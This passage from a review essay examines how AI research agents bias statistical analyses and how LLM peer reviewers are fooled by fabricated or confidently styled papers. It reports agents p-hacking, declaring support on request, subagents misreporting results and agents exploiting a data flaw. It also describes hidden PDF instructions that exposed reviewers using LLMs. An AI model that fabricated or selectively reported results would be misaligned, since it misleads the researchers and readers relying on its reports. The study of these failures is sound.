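An expert with enough information would recognise the failures that Luo and colleagues studied as mistakes. Cases where every step is defensible are harder. Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) deliberately created such cases in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, using four disputed questions: whether immigration reduces support for the welfare state, whether coffee affects health, whether social media harms teenagers' mental health, and whether the balance of two groups of gut bacteria affects body weight.

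For each question, they gave agents the same data and one of two opposing beliefs, stated in a short paragraph. They told every agent to analyse the data rigorously and asked none to reach a particular result. Each agent fitted ten statistical models in each of ten rounds, then picked one of the 100 as its finding. A run took about 15 minutes and cost about $1.68. They did 20 runs for each belief on each question, 160 in all.

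The agents' conclusions followed their assigned beliefs on all four questions. On immigration, the agents can be compared with 42 human research teams with known views that had already analysed the same survey. Teams for and against immigration differed by an average of 2.8 percentage points in their estimates of how much support for welfare changes when the immigrant share of the population rises by one point. The agents' estimates differed by 2.0 percentage points, or 72% of the human gap. The agents still disagreed, though by less, when Miao and colleagues shuffled the immigration figures among countries and years to remove any real relationship.

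The agents' logs show how this happened. In the first round, agents with opposing beliefs got nearly the same results but interpreted them differently. When a simple model suggested that immigration reduces support for welfare, an agent with anti-immigration views took this as evidence, while one with pro-immigration views suspected that differences between countries were distorting the result and adjusted for them. Both responses are reasonable. The second agent was also more likely to measure immigration by how many people arrive than by how many immigrants already live in a country, and analyses that used arrivals were more likely to produce a positive estimate of immigration's effect. The gap between the agents' results grew over the ten rounds and widened again when each agent chose its final result.

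Review did little to stop this. An AI reviewer passed 137 of the 160 analyses (86%) as free of major methodological errors. Three people with doctoral-level training in statistics judged each of 40 analyses without knowing that an AI had produced them, and a majority passed 31 (78%). Analyses from both sides passed at similar rates. These pass rates may be somewhat inflated, because another agent had repaired faults in the analyses before review and the human reviewers did not agree with one another very well. Still, a reader who saw any one of these results would usually have had no good reason to reject it.

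### Measuring how unusual an analysis is

Miao and colleagues propose a way to detect this kind of selection, which they call the m-value, short for multiverse value. A p-value keeps the analysis fixed and considers how the result would vary with new data. The m-value keeps the data fixed and considers how the result would vary with other defensible analyses. Let T be the result of an analysis drawn at random from a pool of defensible ones, and let t₀ be the result that a paper reports. Then

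m = 2 × min{Pr(T ≤ t₀), Pr(T ≥ t₀)}

The m-value is twice the share of analyses with results at least as high as the reported one, or twice the share with results at least as low, whichever is smaller. It is near 1 for a result in the middle of the pool and near 0 for one at the edge.

To build the pool, agents with opposing and neutral beliefs run many analyses and log all of them, and an AI reviewer removes the flawed ones. For the immigration question, this left 4,392 analyses and cost about $100 in total. The team compared them by Z-statistic, the estimate divided by its standard error. Values beyond about 2 in either direction count as significant. The middle 95% of the pool ran from −5.3 to 2.9, so the same data could support a strongly significant negative effect or a significant positive one. A paper that reported a Z of 2.9 would have an m-value of 0.05, because about 2.5% of the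 pool is at least that high. One human team reported a Z of −12.2, which had an m-value of 0.03.

If the human teams had picked analyses at random from this pool, 5% of their results would have had an m-value below 0.05. Instead, 13.5% of their results did, including 40% of the statistically significant ones. Miao and colleagues interpret this as a sign of selective reporting.

Selective reporting is a plausible explanation, but not the only one. About a fifth of the human analyses used kinds of models that the agents never tried, and some could look extreme for that reason alone. An analysis with a low m-value can also be correct, for example if it corrects for a source of bias that most analysts overlook. A low m-value is therefore best used as a reason to ask why a paper chose its analysis. The m-value also depends on which agents build the pool, although a pool built with OpenAI's Codex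 agent instead of Anthropic's Claude Code ranked the human results in nearly the same order.

Defenders of automation can also use the method to give a good reply to the first premise. Human teams rarely record the analyses they discard, while agents can record every one with little effort. So although agents make it easy to search for a convenient result, they also make it easy to find out how much searching someone would have needed to do to get it.

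### How easily instructions change the verdict

By contrast, another study of the same immigration question found that a stated belief had no detectable effect on agents' average estimates. In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026) ran Claude Code and Codex 20 times each with neutral instructions and 20 times each with a stated belief that immigration reduces support for social policies. The belief changed which methods the agents used, but the number of runs that supported the hypothesis rose only from two to five for Claude Code and from three to four for Codex, which could easily be chance.

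The designs differ in ways that could explain the disagreement. Miao and colleagues made each agent search for ten rounds and then pick one result, which gave beliefs many chances to influence the outcome. Alizadeh and colleagues averaged all the estimates from a run, so a biased choice among them would not show up. They also used newer models and compared a belief with no belief, whereas Miao and colleagues compared two opposing beliefs. A stated belief probably does more harm when an agent has to search at length and report a single finding, and empirical papers often have one main finding.

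Alizadeh and colleagues got a much larger effect when they told the agents to favour results that fit the hypothesis. Claude Code's estimates barely changed, but the share of its runs that declared support for the hypothesis rose from 10% to 90%. It rarely lowered its standards openly. More often, it set no rule in its plan for what would count as support, then decided at the end. Codex changed little, with support rising from three runs to five. An audit that compared only the estimates would have almost entirely missed the change in Claude Code. These results also suggest that a simple precaution is to make an agent state, before it starts, what result would count against the hypothesis.

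Liu's study of return predictability tested stronger models on simulated data, so the right answer was known. Each agent received 700 months of returns and eight possible predictors, and had to predict whether its own forecast would beat the historical average. When the data contained no signal, the agents still predicted that it would in 16% to 44% of cases, depending on the model. A standard statistical test that corrects for the number of predictors gave a false positive in 8% of the same cases.

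Liu had not told the agents how strong the evidence had to be, and they accepted weak evidence. The three commercial agents detected real signals about as well as an equally lenient statistical test. Liu then added one sentence telling the agents to claim success only if they could reject the hypothesis of no predictability at the 5% level, taking into account everything they had tried.

| Agent | False positives, no rule | False positives, 5% rule | Signals detected, no rule | Signals detected, 5% rule |
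|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 34% | 3% | 74% | 45% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 20% | 0% | 59% | 6% |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 41% | 1% | 71% | 15% |

The sentence nearly eliminated false positives, but it made the two GPT agents so cautious that they missed most real signals, whereas the standard test detected 56% of them. The agents also responded to hints about earlier research. On a separate set of simulated data, Claude Opus 5.5 expected to beat the average in 61% of cases after reading that previous studies pointed to a real signal, and in 32% after reading that success was very unlikely. Some agents exploited a flaw in that data, but the effect remained when Liu allowed for it. A good scientist should also take earlier evidence into account, but a swing this large means that one sentence in the instructions can decide the conclusion, and readers of a paper would probably never see that sentence.

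Evidence also comes from ordinary use at Meta, where employees use an agent to help analyse A/B tests, which show different versions of a product to different users and compare the results. *Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale* (Daley, Gorbachev and colleagues, 2026) reports that the agent recommended p-hacking in a number of sessions, for example by removing days with unfavourable results. The paper doesn't report how often this happened, so it is impossible to say whether the agent made p-hacking more common or only left a record of p-hacking that would have happened anyway. But employees were directing the work in these sessions, and some had asked the agent to look for a way to reach significance.

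### Agents that gave up their claims

The best evidence against the critics comes from two detailed case studies. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two machine-learning papers that were not yet public. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of model use and additional computing power. The original papers' authors then graded the results.

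The team searched the logs and code for reward hacking, which it defined as hiding or misrepresenting experiments to support a more compelling conclusion, and found no significant cases. The agents started with ambitious claims and dropped them when experiments failed, although they knew that reviewers would score their papers and a positive result would have been more appealing. In five cases, a subagent doing part of the work for the main agent made up or misreported a result. The main agent had instructions to check such work and caught all five. Before the runs, seven of the eleven collaborators who answered the question had predicted that the agents would p-hack or cherry-pick.

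This is encouraging, and it contrasts with an earlier system's results. *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* describes a system based on Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Code. Three of its four research projects failed, and its recurring faults included declaring success despite obvious failures. Newer models may be more honest about failure, or the instruction to double-check may have made the difference.

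The agents were honest, but their choices were still unsound. The original authors rejected both papers. One of them, David Africa, wrote that the results "seem clearly a result of post hoc choices". Both objected to how the agents chose their data and experiments. One agent tried a few methods without success and concluded that no method of that kind could work. This is also a misleading use of researcher degrees of freedom, though it produces a false negative instead of a false positive.

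Two papers are a very small sample, and some of the researchers are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without human help. Their doubts could have affected how they judged the quality of the research, but give them no obvious reason to exaggerate the agents' honesty. The case studies make it hard to argue that agents will generally cheat when left alone, but the evidence supports the critics' more modest claim that agents make consequential choices that readers cannot see.

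### Keeping the log

Luo and colleagues want journals and conferences to require the process log and code with every paper from an autonomous system. This is a sensible minimum. It adds little work, because the systems produce logs anyway, and Kirgis and colleagues needed logs to show that their agents behaved honestly.

The main weakness of relying on logs is that each log covers only one run. A researcher could run the same system 20 times and submit the best paper with its genuine, complete log, which would not show the other 19 runs. This is a serious gap when a run costs as little as $1.68. Authors can also edit a log, as Luo and colleagues did when they planted faults for their audit. Closing both gaps would require someone other than the author, such as the company that runs the model, to keep a record of every run on a project. But researchers may not want a company to hold a full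 account of their unpublished work.

Meta's agent has a different safeguard. The model decides which analyses to run, but tested code calculates every number in its reports. This should prevent invented figures, but the model can still choose an analysis because it gives a convenient result, so the company also audits completed sessions for signs of p-hacking and requires launch decisions to follow criteria the team set before the experiment.

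### Fixing the analysis in advance

Preregistration is the usual remedy for p-hacking in research done by humans. Researchers publish their hypothesis and analysis plan before they see the data, so they cannot adjust the plan to the results. Preregistration works best when the data do not exist yet. With an existing dataset, an agent could run 100 analyses in 15 minutes, and its owner could then preregister the one that gave the desired result.

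The same problem arises when researchers use an LLM as a measuring instrument, for example to classify thousands of documents. They can reword the instructions until the classifications support their hypothesis. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (Thomas, Gligorić and Shah, 2026) proposes that researchers preregister their exact instructions and settings, then run the analysis on the first suitable model released afterwards, so that they cannot tune the instructions to that model.

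The team tested this on two tasks with known answers. In one, a model classified each of 100 peer reviews from 2020 as written by a person or an AI. Practically all reviewers wrote their own reviews that year. In the other, the model judged which of two consecutive days was lower in calories, using 100 pairs of food diaries. The later day should be lower about half the time. The team tried 11 sets of instructions and settings on 20 models and looked for combinations that produced a false effect. These false effects disappeared with the next model in 73.9% of cases on the first task and 72.7% on the second. In the team's own preregistered experiment, six of seven false effects disappeared. The median wait for a new model would have been about ten days.

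The figure for the diaries is less impressive than it looks. Thomas and colleagues counted a false effect whenever a model picked the later day at least 53% of the time. With 100 pairs, random picks would reach that threshold about 31% of the time, so a chance result would fail to recur about 69% of the time. Most of the false effects may therefore have been small chance fluctuations rather than successful manipulation, and the experiment is weak evidence of how the method would fare against someone who had found a strong and reliable bias. A fresh test that the researcher can't influence is still a good way to expose a lucky result.

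The method also has a narrower scope than its name suggests, because it helps only when the LLM's answers are the data. In the immigration study, the data came from a survey, so a newer model that ran the same preregistered analysis would get the same result, even if someone had chosen that analysis selectively.

For existing data, the closest equivalent is to withhold part of it. The agent can search the rest freely and submit one analysis, which ordinary code then applies to the withheld part under a rule fixed in advance. Liu tried a version of this with the simulated returns, and false positives fell to 5% or less. But the test detected only 25% to 28% of the real signals the agents were given to find, partly because a weak signal is hard to confirm in a smaller dataset. Researchers who use this safeguard will need more data or have to accept missing more real effects.

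## Automated peer review and papers written to please it

A log or a preregistered plan helps only if someone compares it with the paper. Peer reviewers would do most of that work, and the second premise of the argument against full automation is that they cannot catch the choices a paper hides. Many reviewers now use LLMs. This could weaken the premise, because an LLM can quickly go through every appendix. It could also encourage proxy review, which means judging a paper by superficial signs of quality instead of checking its claims.

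### How reviewers use AI

Some of the best figures on LLM use in peer review come from ICML, a leading machine-learning conference that received 24,661 submissions in 2026, nearly four times as many as in 2023. One of its two policies for reviewers banned LLMs, and the other let reviewers use them to understand papers and polish their own text, but not to judge a paper or draft the review. Kim, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review*, surveyed 1,486 of the people involved. Half of the reviewers had used an LLM. Of those, 74% used it to edit their own writing, 67% to understand the paper and 38% to go through related work.

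Among reviewers under the permissive policy, 41% had an LLM check technical correctness, which the rules did not mention, and 16% had it draft an outline or part of the review, which the rules forbade. Among those under the ban, 22.5% used an LLM. ICML tried to catch them by hiding instructions in the PDFs that made an LLM include two telltale phrases in its output. This exposed 398 reviewers who had also submitted papers, and the conference rejected 497 of their submissions. The survey suggests that many more went undetected.

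Reviews written entirely by AI are also common, at least unofficially. The detection company Pangram flagged 21% of the 75,800 reviews at ICLR 2026 as entirely AI-generated, according to *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* (2026). Detectors sometimes mistake polished human reviews for AI-generated ones, so the true share may be lower. AAAI, another AI conference, ran an official pilot of AI reviews in 2026, and 54% of the people in the ICML survey wanted their conference to try clearly labelled AI reviews alongside human ones. Funders are experimenting too. The University of Sheffield's *Can Large Language Models support research grant peer review?* quotes a headline in *Science* about a UK funder that used "AI triage" to reject proposals.

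### Fabricated papers

In *BadScientist*, Jiang, Feng and colleagues (2025) tested whether AI reviewers would accept machine-learning papers that GPT-5 had written with invented results. Three OpenAI models from April 2025, o3, o4-mini and GPT-4.1, reviewed each paper, and the team averaged their scores. To choose the average score needed for acceptance, the team had the same models review 200 real submissions to ICLR 2025. It set a strict threshold, at which the models would accept about the same share of papers as the conference did (32%), and a slightly looser one, at which a real paper had at least an even chance of having been accepted by the conference.

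The team tried six ways of presenting the invented results. The widely quoted 82% acceptance rate is for the most successful one at the looser threshold. At the strict threshold, its rate was 67% and the rates for the other five ranged from 32% to 54%, so even the least successful fabrications did about as well as real submissions.

No human reviewers read these papers, so the experiment cannot show that people would have done better. Invented numbers that are consistent with each other are hard for anyone to spot in a manuscript, and the models, which are now well over a year old, could not run any code. It is more worrying that the models gave accepting scores to papers they had flagged. Depending on how the paper presented its results, o3 raised integrity concerns in 26% to 51% of cases, but still gave between a quarter and a half of those papers an accepting score. When the team told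 the models to look for fabrication as part of the review, the share of papers with at least one warning rose from 57% to 86%, but the acceptance rate also rose, from 28% to 44%.

A conference could fix part of this by adopting a rule that Jiang and colleagues suggest, which is to reject any paper with an integrity warning unless a senior reviewer overrides the warning. But the warnings would have to improve first. On a set of 100 papers, half of them fabricated, o3 distinguished fabricated papers from real ones 67% of the time at best, and the other two models did about as well as chance.

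### Style and authorship

More recent models also respond to wording. In *Style over Substance?*, Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) took 504 submissions to ICLR 2026, half of them accepted, and had Claude Opus 5 rewrite each one in four styles: more confident, less confident, and with the habits of native or non-native writers of English. They told it to leave the scientific content alone, and automated comparisons with the originals suggested that it mostly did. Six models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, then reviewed the versions separately and consistently preferred the confident ones. The difference between native and non-native styles was much smaller and varied by model.

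This may be more of a penalty for hesitation than a reward for confidence, because the less confident versions had about nine times as many hedging expressions as the originals, while the confident versions were much closer to the originals. Hedging can also change the content of a claim, since "may improve" is weaker than "improves". But other evidence also suggests that style affects AI scores. *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment* (2026) cites an experiment by Baumann and colleagues in which an automated rewrite, mostly of style and with no new experiments, raised the AI scores of 60 randomly chosen papers.

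AI reviewers that reward a certain style may favour papers written by AI. *LLM-REval* (Li, Gu and colleagues, 2025) took 100 human-written ICLR submissions and had an agent write papers from the same keywords. A reviewing system built on DeepSeek-R1 then scored them all. The machine-written paper won 66% of the comparisons within a topic and the human one 26%. Human evaluators did not share this preference. The system also kept giving low scores to some human papers that discussed topics such as risk and fairness, even after several revisions, although human evaluators considered those papers valuable.

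Li and colleagues attribute this to the models' bias toward certain writing styles and against critical statements. Another possible explanation is that predicted results can be tidier than real ones, since the agent saved time by predicting the results of its experiments instead of running them. The study also found that human evaluators, too, judged papers to be better after revisions based on the AI reviews.

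*AI's Capability in Assisting Scientific Research in Physics, Astrophysics, and Cosmology II* (2026), a small study, better separates the idea from the write-up. It compared 32 one-page proposals for eight projects, all based on ideas supplied by people. Each project had one proposal written by a person and three written by AI. All four AI reviewers scored the AI-written proposals about a point higher than the human-written ones, but the human reviewers did not. The AI reviewers included Claude Opus 4.8 and ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, so the preference persists in models newer than those of 2025.

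A paper's rating also depends heavily on which model reviews it. *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* (2026) had six recent models review the same 150 papers. Three versions of Gemini and a model called Jev rated 80% to 99% of them weak accept or better, while Claude Haiku and Claude Sonnet did so for 7% to 17%. For comparison, ICLR 2026 accepted 27% of its submissions. The models also ranked the papers differently, so setting a higher acceptance threshold for models that give high ratings would not remove the disagreement. The rank correlation between two models ranged from 0.15 to 0.66, where 1 means they put the papers in the same order and 0 means their orders are unrelated.

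### A second look at favouritism

Data from real conferences make the favouritism look weaker. Sharma, Joachims and Dean (2026), in *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?*, analysed more than 125,000 pairs of papers and reviews from ICLR, NeurIPS and ICML. They used word frequencies to estimate which texts an LLM had helped to write. At ICLR in 2024 and 2025, the average ratings on a ten-point scale were:

| | Review without AI help | Review with AI help | Difference |
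|---|---|---|---|
| Paper without AI help | 5.12 | 5.37 | 0.25 |
| Paper with AI help | 4.15 | 4.78 | 0.63 |

Sharma and colleagues found that reviewers who used AI were more lenient toward weak papers in general, and that AI-assisted papers were more often weak. This could explain why these reviewers seem especially kind to authors who used AI in averages that compare different papers. Among papers reviewed both with and without AI, AI help with the review raised the rating by 0.34 for AI-assisted papers and 0.24 for the rest, a difference that could be chance.

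This does not contradict the experiment by Li and colleagues, which used only machine-generated papers and reviews. At the conferences, people had mostly done the research and could overrule the LLM. Sharma and colleagues also had the 2024 model GPT-4o review papers alone. It gave nearly every paper a 6 or 7, whatever human reviewers thought of it. That is arguably a bigger problem than favouritism, because a reviewer that rates nearly every paper favourably cannot filter out the bad ones.

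People do not seem to follow such advice blindly. Area chairs, the senior researchers who weigh the reviews and recommend a decision, were somewhat more likely to accept a paper when they wrote their summary with AI help, even after Sharma and colleagues controlled for the reviewers' scores. GPT-4o was much harsher than the chairs in this role and would have accepted 19% of a sample of papers, whereas ICLR accepted 47% of them.

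### Trials of AI assistance

Two randomised experiments tested AI that helps human reviewers without replacing them. *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2025) describes a system built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet that commented on reviewers' drafts at ICLR 2025. It pointed out vague criticism, questions that the paper already answered, and rude remarks. The team randomly selected about half of the conference's 44,831 reviews to receive this feedback. Reviewers could ignore it, and the system never scored a paper. The system cost around 50 cents per review.

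Of the reviewers who got feedback, 27% revised their reviews, compared with 9% in the control group. Of those who revised after feedback, 89% adopted at least one suggestion, which is 24% of everyone who got feedback. Two AI researchers also compared original and revised reviews without knowing which was which, and preferred the revised version in 89 of 100 cases. The team drew those cases from reviewers who had adopted more than 60% of the suggestions, so the result doesn't mean that feedback improved 89% of all reviews.

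The feedback probably made many reviews clearer, which helps authors. There is less reason to think it helped reviewers find errors, because most of the comments asked them to be more specific about points they had already made, and by design the system did not suggest new ones. Papers whose reviewers got feedback had an acceptance rate of 32.3%, against 30.8% for the others, a difference that could be due to chance.

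Kim and colleagues ran the other experiment at ICML 2026. Among the 16,877 papers whose authors were willing to have reviewers use LLMs, they randomly moved a tenth to the policy that banned LLMs. The conference accepted 27.0% of the papers under the ban and 26.5% of the others, and average scores were 3.31 and 3.32 out of 6. Reviews under the permissive policy were about 7% longer, and area chairs rated them very slightly higher. Length may explain part of the higher ratings, because padding reviews with useless text raised their ratings in an earlier experiment at NeurIPS.

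*The AI Review Lottery* (Russo, Horta Ribeiro and Davidson, 2025) had suggested a larger effect, finding that AI-assisted reviews raised scores and acceptance rates at ICLR 2024. The ICML result deserves more weight because the experiment was randomised, but it compares policies rather than actual AI use, and many reviewers broke the rules. In a sample of reviews, Pangram classed about 59% as human-written for the papers that moved to the ban, and 37% for the papers that did not. If AI involvement raised a score by a tenth of a point, the groups' average scores would differ by only about 0.02 points, too little to detect. The experiment is good evidence that limited assistance does not greatly distort decisions, but it does not show how well AI would make the judgments itself, which both policies forbade.

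### How well people review

Critics of automated review can make human review sound better than it is. Thakkar and colleagues note that in the 2014 version of NeurIPS's two-committee experiment, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. Kim and colleagues mention an experiment at a large machine-learning conference in which only one of 79 human reviews spotted a flaw the organisers already knew about, while GPT-4, a model from 2023, could find some such flaws. This evidence supports the second premise, but it also makes that premise a weak argument for preferring human reviewers.

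Human scores match final decisions better than AI scores do. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026) looked at 8,015 submissions to ICLR 2026 that had received both human and AI reviews. Given one accepted and one rejected paper, average human scores ranked the accepted paper higher 82% of the time and AI scores 71% of the time. All the reviews together ranked the accepted paper higher 88% of the time. However, the people who made the decisions may have trusted the human reviews more, which would make human scores match the decisions better whether or not they were more accurate.

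Grant reviewers also often disagree with one another. *Scoring Grant Applications with Large Language Models* (2026) found that LLM scores matched the experts' average only weakly, but more closely than individual experts' scores matched each other. That comparison favors the LLM, because an average is less erratic than one person's score. In one-to-one comparisons, the experts agreed with each other more than with the LLM.

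Comparing review scores with later outcomes is more useful. *LLMs Can Assist with Proposal Selection at Large User Facilities* (2025) did this for proposals to use three instruments at the Spallation Neutron Source, a US research facility. LLMs were no worse than human reviewers at identifying proposals with high publication potential, and they cost less than a hundredth as much. Publications are an imperfect measure of good science, but they are separate from the reviewers' scores.

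Human reviewers do not always reward originality either. Northwestern University's *Chatbots are changing who wins research grants, study finds* (2026) reports that proposals with more LLM involvement were less distinctive but more likely to win funding from the US National Institutes of Health. As far as the researchers know, people reviewed these proposals.

### Checking claims instead of predicting scores

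*Preventing the Collapse of Peer Review Requires Verification-First AI* (You, Cao and Gurevych, 2026) argues that AI should audit papers instead of trying to match human reviews or scores, the usual goal for AI reviewers. Human reviewers have little time and rely partly on proxies, so a machine that imitates their scores adds more scores without adding any checking. An AI auditor would test a paper's evidence, for example by checking whether the code does what the text describes, and leave a record for others to inspect.

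They support this with a simple model. Each paper has a true scientific value T and receives a score S. With probability q, reviewers verify the paper and score it by its true value. Otherwise they use proxies and give it T + Δ, where Δ is an error unrelated to T. You and colleagues derive the correlation between score and true value as

ρ = 1 / √(1 + (1 − q)² r)

where r is the variance of the errors divided by the variance of true value. If the two variances are equal and reviewers verify half the papers, the correlation is 0.89. If they verify a tenth, it is 0.74. When the errors have four times the variance of true value, these figures fall to 0.71 and 0.49.

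In the formula, every score is a blend of verified and unverified judgment. If reviewers instead check some papers fully and others not at all, as the verbal description implies, (1 − q)² should be 1 − q, and the correlation in the first example drops from 0.89 to 0.82. This makes the case for checking somewhat stronger.

The share of papers that reviewers can verify depends on the number of claims R, the cost C of settling one, and the reviewers' total capacity B:

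q = B / (R × C), up to a maximum of 1

Once reviewers are at capacity, doubling the number of claims halves the share they can verify, and You et al. expect authors to respond by putting less effort into being correct. AI that checks claims would raise the share verified, while AI that predicts review scores would leave it unchanged.

The proposal has the right aim, and it would catch papers like those in *BadScientist*, which had no experiments behind them. In the model, full verification makes scores match true value perfectly, and true value includes novelty, but no audit can settle how novel or important a paper is. Wang, Spinde and colleagues (2026), in *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority*, examined ten criteria from thirteen sets of reviewing guidelines to see which ones reviewers can judge against reliable evidence when they decide. Only completeness of reporting came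 close to meeting that standard. Evidence was limited for technical correctness, methods and reproducibility, and there was none for novelty, significance, clarity or fit with the venue. A conference that relied on audits alone could therefore accept many papers that are correct but unimportant.

Checking claims would also miss many of the hidden choices that the second premise is about. In the immigration experiment by Miao and colleagues, an auditor who reran any one analysis would have got the same number as the agent and found no mistake. The auditor would have to run the alternatives or read the process log to see that another defensible analysis gives the opposite answer. Even with logs, the auditor that Luo and colleagues tested was unreliable. Outside computing, the evidence often starts with a physical measurement. Software can rerun the statistics on a table of laboratory readings,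 but it cannot determine from the table alone whether anyone took the readings.

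## How cheap papers change what researchers are rewarded for

The third premise of the argument against full automation is that researchers advance their careers by getting papers accepted, so they will use autonomous systems to game the publication process. Most of the reasoning behind this premise is older than LLMs and comes from economics and research on how scientific methods spread. Reviewers get almost no credit for the hours it takes to read a process log or rerun an analysis, and authors get little credit for care that nobody checks.

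### Rewarding what is easy to count

*The natural selection of bad science* (Smaldino and McElreath, 2016) gives the usual wording of Goodhart's law: "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". The law is named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who made a similar point about monetary policy in 1975. A researcher's paper count is a fair sign of productivity until people start publishing to raise it.

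Citations have the same weakness. A researcher's h-index is the largest number h such that h of their papers have at least h citations each. To show how easy it is to inflate, one group wrote six fake papers under an invented name, cited their own work throughout, and put the papers on a university server. After Google indexed them, the group's h-indices on Google Scholar rose sharply. Most researchers don't do this, but they are under pressure to publish more. Evolutionary biologists hired by the CNRS, France's national research organisation, in 2005 had an average of 12.5 publications, while those hired in 2013 had 22.

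The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed in 1991 why rewarding the measurable part of a job can be worse than offering no reward. Suppose a worker divides the day between two tasks, and the employer can measure only one and so pays extra only for that one. The worker shifts hours to the measured task, and a bigger reward shifts more of them. If the employer badly needs both tasks done, a fixed salary can be the better contract. In research, the measured task is getting papers accepted. The unmeasured tasks include repeating an experiment whose result looks too good and abandoning a project that isn't working. A permanent post is close to a fixed-salary contract, but researchers usually have to publish a lot to get one.

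You et al. use the same result to explain why, in fields where claims arrive faster than anyone can check them, many successful professors spend their time on fundraising and staffing instead of verifying their group's work.

### How bad methods spread without cheating

Smaldino and McElreath argue that research methods can get worse without anyone meaning to game the system. Laboratories whose habits produce more papers win more jobs and train more students, who take those habits with them.

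They built a simulation to check that this reasoning is consistent. Each laboratory repeatedly tests hypotheses and tries to publish the results. More effort per study means fewer false positives but also fewer studies. Old laboratories close, and new ones copy the methods of laboratories that have published a lot, with small random changes. Over the generations, effort falls and a growing share of published findings is false, even though the simulation includes no cheating or career planning.

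Kohrt, Smaldino and colleagues (2023), in *Replication of the natural selection of bad science*, rebuilt the simulation from its written description, and the programmer avoided looking at the original code until the new version was running. The main result held. In one set of runs, laboratories ended up "confirming" 67% of the false hypotheses they tested. The team also found a coding error in the original. After they fixed it, laboratories went through a period of doing almost nothing but replications, because careless replications were an easy way to publish, and quality still fell.

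As real-world evidence, Smaldino and McElreath looked at statistical power, the chance that a study detects a real effect. The psychologist Jacob Cohen warned in 1962 that power in psychology was alarmingly low. Across 44 reviews of the social and behavioural sciences covering the next five decades, average power to detect a small effect was 24%, with no sign of improvement. This fits the theory only loosely, because the simulation predicts that methods get worse, whereas power stayed about the same. A simpler explanation is that large studies are expensive. The data do show that decades of good advice did little to raise power.

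Autonomous research systems could strengthen or weaken this process. Methods would spread faster, because a laboratory can adopt someone else's software in an afternoon, while training a generation of students takes years. If researchers favour whichever system gets the most papers accepted, a habit such as picking the experiment with the best test score, which Luo and colleagues found in The AI Scientist, could become normal without anyone deciding that it should. But careful laboratories lose out in the simulation because care is slow. When experiments run on a computer, an agent can repeat one twenty times overnight, which should weaken the selection against careful work.

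### What an automated paper costs

Developers' estimates of the cost per paper vary widely. In 2024, Sakana AI estimated that a paper from the first version of The AI Scientist cost about $15. For the later work, Scientific American reports that Jeff Clune estimates a formally passable paper takes around $140 and 15 hours, whereas a graduate student might need a full semester to write a first accepted workshop paper. Lopez-Lira (2026), in *ZeroPaper*, estimates that a paper costs about $2 when the system runs on a $200 monthly subscription, but about $2,000 when the same model use is billed at metered rates.

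The most informative figure comes from Tang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *FARS*, because it covers everything that a system produced in one continuous run. FARS is an autonomous research system from the company Analemma. The developers gave it nine topics in AI research and let it range beyond them. In 417 hours it wrote 166 papers for about $186,000, or $1,120 each. (An article in Stuff gives about $1,100 for all 166, which is roughly the cost of one.)

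Volunteers then reviewed 140 of the papers on the scale used by the ICLR conference. Only 16 papers (11.4%) had an average score at the acceptance threshold, and 14 of those had a single reviewer. Of the 95 papers with at least two reviews, two reached the threshold. The reviewed papers cost about $9,800 for each one that reached it, or $53,000 if only papers with at least two reviews count, which is more than most doctoral students earn in a year. These results may overstate the quality of the system's papers, since the standard made allowances for short papers and two of the system's developers were among the reviewers.

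So in early 2026, papers were cheap to produce only if they didn't have to be good. Better models have probably made good papers cheaper since then. Someone gaming the system can also do better than the average suggests by submitting only the most promising papers and sending rejected ones to other venues, which costs almost nothing. If a paper has a 10% chance at each venue and the decisions are independent, five attempts give it a 41% chance of being accepted somewhere.

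Reviewers also scored the papers higher on presentation, which averaged 2.46 out of 4, than on soundness (2.15) or contribution (2.00). The system was better at producing something that looks like a paper than at finding something worth reporting, and people who game peer review can exploit that gap. Sakana AI worries about this too, writing in *The AI Scientist Generates its First Peer-Reviewed Scientific Publication* that it wants to keep the technology from reaching a point where its only purpose is to pass peer review.

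### One author's choice

You and colleagues model how an author responds when reviewers check little. The author has one unit of effort and spends a share e of it on being right and the rest on looking right. The author's payoff is

f(e) + (1 − q) × g × (1 − e)

Here f(e) is the return on real quality, which rises more slowly as e grows. As before, q is the chance that reviewers verify the paper, and g is the return on polish when they don't. The best choice of e is where a little more real quality brings the same return as a little more polish, so f′(e) = (1 − q)g.

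If f′(e) is 1 − e and g is 1, an author puts half of their effort into being right when reviewers verify half of all papers, and a tenth when they verify a tenth. If (1 − q)g is at least as large as f′(0), the author puts no effort into being right. AI writing tools raise g and a surge in submissions lowers q, so both push authors to put less effort into being right.

### Authors and reviewers together

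That model takes reviewers' behaviour as given. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) models how authors and reviewers respond to each other. Authors do either acceptance-oriented research, planned around what reviewers reward, or exploratory research, whose reception is less certain. Reviewers either check the important claims or do proxy review. All of these practices are possible with or without AI.

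Let x be the share of authors doing acceptance-oriented research and y the share of reviews that rely on proxies. The model depends on two differences in payoff:

- Authors gain α + βy by choosing acceptance-oriented over exploratory research.
- Reviewers gain γ + κx by choosing proxy review over careful review.

The parameter α is the author's gain from acceptance-oriented work when every reviewer is careful. It equals what such work saves in production costs minus what the author loses because careful reviewers are less likely to accept it. β determines how quickly this gain grows as proxy review spreads. γ is the time that proxies save reviewers at the basic workload, minus the benefit reviewers get from being accurate, and κ reflects the extra load that acceptance-oriented papers create.

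If α and γ are negative while β and κ are positive, each group has a tipping point. Authors switch to acceptance-oriented work once y passes y* = −α/β, and reviewers switch to proxies once x passes x* = −γ/κ. Liu and colleagues assume that a practice spreads when it pays better:

dx/dt = x(1 − x)(α + βy)

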